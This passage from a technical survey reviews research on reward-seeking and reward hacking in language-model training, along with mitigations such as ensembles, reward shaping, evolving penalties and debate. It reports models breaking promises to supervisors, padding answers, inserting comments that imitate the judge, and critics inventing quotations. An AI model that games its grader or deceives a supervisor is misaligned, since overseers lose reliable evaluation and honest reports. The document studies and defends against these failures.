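OpenAI later helped to study reward-seeking, a more general effect of training on rewards in which a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader, the process that scores its outputs. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this dependence in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking because a model can exploit a grader out of habit, without any representation of it, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

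The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards code written with list comprehensions, while users prefer for-loops. The other copy's documents stated the reverse. If the first copy then writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap in the grader's favour is 50 percentage points. The opposite preferences matter because a model trained only on documents about the grader might infer that users want the same style and write code to suit them.

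They applied this test to several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users and OpenAI's leadership. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against leadership or against a fictional EU law. These comparisons serve as controls because a general increase in suggestibility should have widened those gaps too.

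In a second test, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could complete its task only by using it. The documents stated either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives these rates of broken promises, each from about 300 attempts.

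| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the late version's rate before it trained on any documents, so the documents describing a grader that rewards task completion had little effect. The documents describing a grader that rewards honesty removed most of the dishonesty. Both sets lowered the early version's rate well below its starting point. The researchers suspect that the documents drew attention to honesty in general.

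To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained to exploit its rewards. Its average gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed far less in a similar model based on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's view that this model had learned the behaviour less thoroughly.

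The o3 result comes from a single training run, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The invented documents described a grader for code, so the study doesn't show whether scalar or generative reward models produce more reward-seeking. The released o3 also had safety training that the versions studied lacked. If the effect is general, however, it makes the benchmarks that developers use to detect hacking less reliable. A model that responds to what a grader rewards may do well on any test it recognises as graded, and Højmark and colleagues found that some models could recognise the researchers' test when the prompt stated the grader's preference. In one transcript, the model chose the users' preference because it expected the graders to reward that choice.

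## Tested ways to reduce exploitation

Many of the fixes in large training runs, such as NVIDIA's length adjustment, each addressed a single exploit after engineers noticed it. Researchers have also tested more general remedies. Some make the reward model harder to exploit, some change how its judgements are converted into rewards, and others adapt the training process to exploits as they appear.

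### Ensembles and shared errors

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the scores, usually by averaging. If one model overrates a response by chance, the others probably won't, so the average is more reliable. An early study, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), tested this with best-of-n sampling and PPO. Afrin and Shihab (2026) recount in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that later work found ensembles help, but some failures still get high scores from every model.

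An ensemble of reward models can offer no protection against a bias toward long answers if all its members share that bias. Suppose three reward models each add 0.3 points per 100 words, and each also makes a small error of its own. A concise 200-word answer that deserves a 7 would score about 7.6, while a padded 800-word answer that deserves a 6 would score about 8.4, so the ensemble would prefer the worse answer.

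| | Concise answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Shared length bonus | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Score from model 1 | 7.8 | 8.2 |
| Score from model 2 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| Score from model 3 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| Average score | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| Lowest score | 7.3 | 8.2 |
| Standard deviation of the scores | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Averaging cancels the models' separate errors but not the length bonus, so the padded answer scores 0.8 higher when it should score 1 lower. More cautious rules also rank the padded answer first. It has the higher minimum score, and a penalty for disagreement would increase its lead because the models' scores for it are closer together.

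In general, if each of $J$ models has error variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Averaging five models with uncorrelated errors reduces the variance to a fifth. With a correlation of 0.6, it falls only to 68%, and adding more models can never bring it below 60%. Afrin and Shihab also bound how much the average score overstates the quality of the best-scoring of $K$ responses. For normally distributed errors with variance $v$ after averaging, the expected overstatement is at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$, apart from any constant offset. With $\sigma = 1$ and 32 responses, this bound is 2.6 points for one model, 2.2 for five models with a correlation of 0.6, and 1.2 for five with independent errors.

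The scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If three models overrate a padded answer by the same amount, their scores are the same as if the answer were that good. Detecting the error requires an outside measure of quality, such as a known answer or a human rating.

Afrin and Shihab found that combining four real reward models reduced the error variance only about as much as 1.5 independent models would. But they measured the errors against another learned model, and any noise in that model looks like an error that all four share, so the true figure may be higher than 1.5. In another test, five reward models scored 32 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems, all written by a very small language model. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although 37% had a correct answer among the 32. Averaging five models beat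 using one by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and more elaborate ways of combining the scores did no better than the plain average. These tests used reward models to choose among finished answers, and a small pilot that trained policies with DPO was inconclusive.

### Reducing what a scalar model can reward

A standard reward head can give weight to any internal feature of the language model, including features that merely tend to accompany good answers. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, designed a scalar model, BNRM, that relies on fewer of them. It describes each response by a list of factor strengths $\theta_k$ and gives each factor a weight $\phi_k$ that is the same for all responses:

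$$r = \sum_k \theta_k\,\phi_k$$

A factor's strength in an answer and its weight in the score can't be negative, and training pulls both towards zero unless the preference labels support a larger value. A factor that responds to length can therefore be strong in a long answer but add almost nothing to the score, because its weight is near zero. However, if annotators consistently preferred longer answers, the labels would support that factor and its weight could stay high.

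On the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.488 for a standard model and 0.123 for BNRM. The evidence from policy training is weaker. Duan and colleagues used PPO to train two 8-billion-parameter policies on 20,000 prompts and report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points across eight benchmarks, but the individual scores in their table imply gains of only 7.5 and 0.2 points. For the first policy, 4.9 of the 7.5 points come from one trivia test, where the score rose from 33% to 72%. For the second, four of the five competing methods had higher averages than BNRM.

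Two human experts preferred the first policy to its starting model in 51% of comparisons and the starting model in 31%. This suggests that training helped, but not that BNRM helped more than a standard reward model would have.

Researchers can also edit a trained scalar model directly. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) begins with RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each containing a good response and a flawed one of similar length and structure. About two thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. For these, two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good answers, GPT-5-mini added one flaw to each answer, and law students reviewed the results. The 13 kinds of flaw include fake authority, missing steps in an argument and deleted caveats.

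Eight scalar models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters preferred the good response in 68% to 84% of test pairs. Results on some flaws were much worse than these averages. One model with 3 billion parameters scored 74% overall but chose the good response in only 21% of pairs where the flawed one had lost its caveats. Larger models were not reliably better, and the largest did worse overall than two smaller ones.

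HARVE, the editing method, relies on the fact that a scalar score is a weighted sum of internal features. For example, a reward head might give a weight of 3 to confident tone and 4 to correct content. A good response with values of 1 for tone and 2 for content scores 11, while a flawed response with values of 3 and 1 scores 13. Setting the tone weight to zero changes the good response's score to 8 and the flawed one's to 4.

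In a real model, the flaw rarely corresponds to a single feature. The researchers therefore take pairs that fool the model, average the difference between the internal features of the flawed and good responses, and repeat this for the three or four kinds of flaw that the model handles worst. If $P$ projects onto the resulting directions and $w$ is the reward head, the edited head is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

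HARVE requires no further training. On the flaws it targeted, it raised the share of correct choices by an average of 21.1 percentage points and beat the better of two fine-tuning methods by 13.7 points. On the other flaws, the gain averaged only about 1 point. According to the paper's text, all eight models improved on these, but its table shows declines of up to 1.9 points for three of them.

The choice of $\alpha$ could create a new weakness. A value of 1 removes the unwanted directions, but the researchers chose values between 1.1 and 2.5, which reverse them. In the example, a value of 1.5 would change the weight on confident tone from 3 to −1.5. A policy could then raise its score by sounding less confident than it should. Testing for this would require training policies against the edited models with reinforcement learning, which the researchers did not do.

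### Bounding the reward

Another remedy leaves the reward model alone and changes the number that reaches the training algorithm. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a reward that is bounded, rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), subtracts the score of a reference response and applies the logistic function:

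$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

The reward can be computed by applying a sigmoid to the difference between the scalar model's scores for the response and a reference. This gives the model's estimate of the probability that the response beats the reference, and the same conversion delayed hacking in Echo-N1. Increasing the score difference from 0 to 1 raises the reward by 0.23, but increasing it from 5 to 6 raises the reward by only 0.004, so a policy gains little from pushing a high score higher.

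The researchers compared PAR with other methods by training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 prompts. The table shows how often another language model, DeepSeek-V3, preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting policy's, adjusted for length.

| Reward | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| No PPO training | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
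| Score with a separate output for length | 0.0% | 3,672 |
| Score clipped around its running average | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Score from a model with averaged weights | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Clipping limits every score but still failed, probably because the limits follow the running average, which rises with the policy's scores. The method with a separate output for length is meant to remove length bias, but the policy trained with it wrote the longest answers.

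Averaging the weights of five reward models prevented the collapse. This method is similar to an ensemble but takes less compute, since the trainer runs only one model. The five models learned from the same preference data and probably shared many biases, so the result suggests that errors particular to one model contributed to the collapse. Weight averaging could also have helped by narrowing the range of scores.

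PAR also remained effective over a second pass through the data. On another dialogue dataset, policies based on Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1-8B collapsed with raw scores but stayed stable with PAR. A policy based on Qwen3-4B did not collapse with either reward. Two of the researchers rated 200 comparisons and preferred PAR's answers in 70% and 71.5% of them, close to the 68.5% from the language model that judged those runs.

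PAR mainly keeps quality high for longer, so the exact stopping point matters less. It did little to improve the best policy in a run. Its effect was also smaller with GRPO. Fu and colleagues attribute this to PPO's extra network for predicting rewards, which works poorly with very large values. GRPO doesn't use such a network. Another possible reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies the small differences that remain near PAR's upper limit.

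### Learning from ties

PAR limits high scores after the reward model has produced them, whereas tie labels discourage the model from producing them. Lian and colleagues, whose video experiments showed a large benefit from ties at almost unchanged accuracy, used the following loss for two equally good videos whose scores differ by $\Delta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

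The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2, so training brings the scores closer together. The researchers used ties only between good videos, since one bad video can be much worse than another.

Suppose a group contains four good videos and four bad ones, and the bad ones all score 0. A model trained without ties might score the good ones 9, 3, 3 and 3 because the first has an irrelevant feature that raises its score. GRPO then gives the first video an advantage of 2.32 and the other good ones 0.26. If all four good videos score 3, each gets an advantage of 1, and the irrelevant feature adds no advantage. Static accuracy is the same in both cases, because every good video outscores every bad one.

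Annotators also agreed more often when they marked each video as a pass or a fail (77% of the time) than when they compared two videos (55%). Nothing in the loss is specific to video, but Lian and colleagues did not test it on language models.

### Rankings against anchor responses

How a generative judge's verdicts are converted into a reward can matter more than whether the reward model is a judge or a scalar model. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO, using reward models of the same size and several ways of producing the reward. Their anchor method counts each response's wins against fixed responses from a reference policy.

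| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 33.2% | 7.4% | 42.0% |
| Judge's token probability | 35.8% | 7.8% | 41.2% |
| Judge's wins against anchors | 39.4% | 11.0% | 47.8% |
| The same, with eight votes per comparison | 41.3% | 11.2% | 48.6% |

The second and third rows use the same judge, so the gain comes from the conversion and the additional comparisons. Language models score the two chat benchmarks and may share the judge's preferences. But MATH-500 has known answers, and accuracy there rose by 6.6 points, so it is unlikely that the policy merely learned to produce responses that language models score highly.

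The extra votes require many more judge calls. A group of eight responses, with eight anchors and eight votes per comparison, needs 512. Repeated votes remove random variation in the judge's verdicts but, as with an ensemble, leave any consistent bias in place. Performance levelled off or fell slightly with 256 anchors.

Wang and colleagues reported benchmark results but did not test whether their method delays reward hacking. Once a policy learns to beat all the anchors for a prompt, it stops learning from that prompt, as also happens with a binary reward and a single reference answer.

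### Adding penalties during training

The remedies described so far are chosen before training begins, when nobody knows which flaw the policy will find. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) look for exploits while the policy trains. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores, looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to favour, and can add one penalty. A smaller judge model checks every response against the current penalties, and each match lowers the reward by 0.5. The system drops a penalty once the policy no longer triggers it.

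The researchers tested this method, called Dynalize, on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen policy that wrote counselling replies and short stories. Scalar models trained on human preferences supplied the main reward. With these rewards alone, about 60% of the counselling replies came to start with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The share of the policy's reasoning that named the online forum where the story prompts originated rose from 1% to 59%, although the reward model did not directly score the reasoning.

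| Reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, step 200 | Writing, best | Writing, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Scalar model with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the penalties, quality peaked higher and then fell less. GLM 5.2, the language model that wrote the penalties, also judged the counselling benchmark, so its scores could have been biased towards a policy trained on those penalties. But the advantage was just as clear when another model, Kimi-K3, was the judge.

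The method can penalize a pattern only after it has appeared in several responses. Common patterns also continued at low rates after the penalties began. If a pattern raises the reward model's score by more than the 0.5-point penalty, the policy still gains by using it, so the penalty has to suit the scale of the scores. The policy could also learn to exploit the judge that applies the penalties, for example by writing a pattern in a form that the judge misses.

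### Retraining on discovered exploits

Developers can also use a list of exploits as training data. In adversarial training, they search for responses that the reward model overrates and train it to score them lower, as Bukharin and colleagues did in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025). Other results are mixed. Zhao and colleagues' retrained verifier rejected nearly all near-empty answers, but MiniMax's adversarial examples often failed to protect its judge from exploitation once reinforcement learning began.

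Baldo and colleagues tested retraining the reward model on a policy's exploits. They paired high-scoring counselling replies that triggered no penalty with replies to the same prompts that triggered at least one. They added about 15,000 such pairs to the original 30,000 and trained a new reward model. A new policy exploited this model too, and quality again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Most of the exploits differed from the earlier ones. Static accuracy had barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, so it did not show which exploits retraining had removed or which remained.

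The researchers retrained the reward model only once and then started a new run. Retraining repeatedly during a run might work better, since the policy would have less time to exploit each version. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts a benefit from training in rounds, but they did not test this prediction, and Moonshot published no control experiment for its continually updated judge.

### Debate

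A debate gives the judge an argument against the response before the judge decides. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer a mathematics problem as the solver, then argue as the critic that the answer is wrong. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that doesn't change during training. It reads both texts and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the solver, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

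The problems had known answers, which the researchers used to measure accuracy but not to reward the policy in the debate.

| Training | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Reward for matching the known answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. The researchers consider its effect later in training more important. Without the critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

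Slower training could also account for some of the delay. To keep debate training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the solver. The policy therefore took longer to learn to solve problems, and may also have taken longer to learn to fool the judge. This doesn't obviously explain the higher peak. A run without a critic at the same lower learning rate would help separate the effect of the rate from that of the critic.

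The critic can exploit the judge as well. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but leave little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training without such restrictions probably leads to hacking of the judge by default. They report that in a similar study by Wells and colleagues (2026), accuracy rose but exploitation by the critic got worse.

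The critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem when the judge could not reason before answering and had to keep its response under 50 words. Letting the solver reply made this judge more reliable and raised accuracy almost to the level of debate with the stronger judge. The replies were often aggressive, with bold text and capital letters.

Simpler changes to the same setup did not help. The policy exploited the judge sooner when the judge compared two solutions instead of judging one. A critic that did not learn along with the solver gave results similar to or worse than the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues have not yet tested debate on tasks such as essays or advice, where a persuasive but wrong critique may be harder to recognise.

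### Where the remedies apply and how long the tests ran

Some remedies depend on the form of the reward model. HARVE requires a numerical head to edit, and debate requires a judge that can follow an argument. PAR offers little to a pairwise judge because the judge's probability of a win is already bounded. Other remedies could work with both scalar and generative reward models, but researchers have usually tested them with only one.

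Few of the tests were long. Baldo and colleagues' runs each produced about 102,000 responses, compared with about 5.3 million for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Their 200 steps may also have been too few for the kind of deception that emerged late in runs with reasoning judges to appear. Kenton and colleagues report progress as a percentage of the run, so its length is hard to compare with the others.

| Remedy | Suitable reward models | Test in reinforcement learning |
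|---|---|---|
| Averaged scores | both | PPO in the 2023 study, and an inconclusive DPO pilot in 2026 |
| Averaged weights | tested with scalar | one pass through 33,000 prompts |
| BNRM | scalar | one pass through 20,000 prompts |
| HARVE | scalar | none |
| PAR | scalar | two passes through 33,000 prompts, and shorter tests of other policies |
| Tie labels | tested with scalar | video generation only |
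| Wins against anchors | generative, pairwise | 7,500 prompts, with no test for hacking |
| Penalties added during training | both, tested with scalar | 200 steps, about 102,000 responses |
| Retraining on exploits | both, tested with scalar | one retraining, followed by renewed hacking |
| Debate | generative | well past the point where accuracy fell without a critic |
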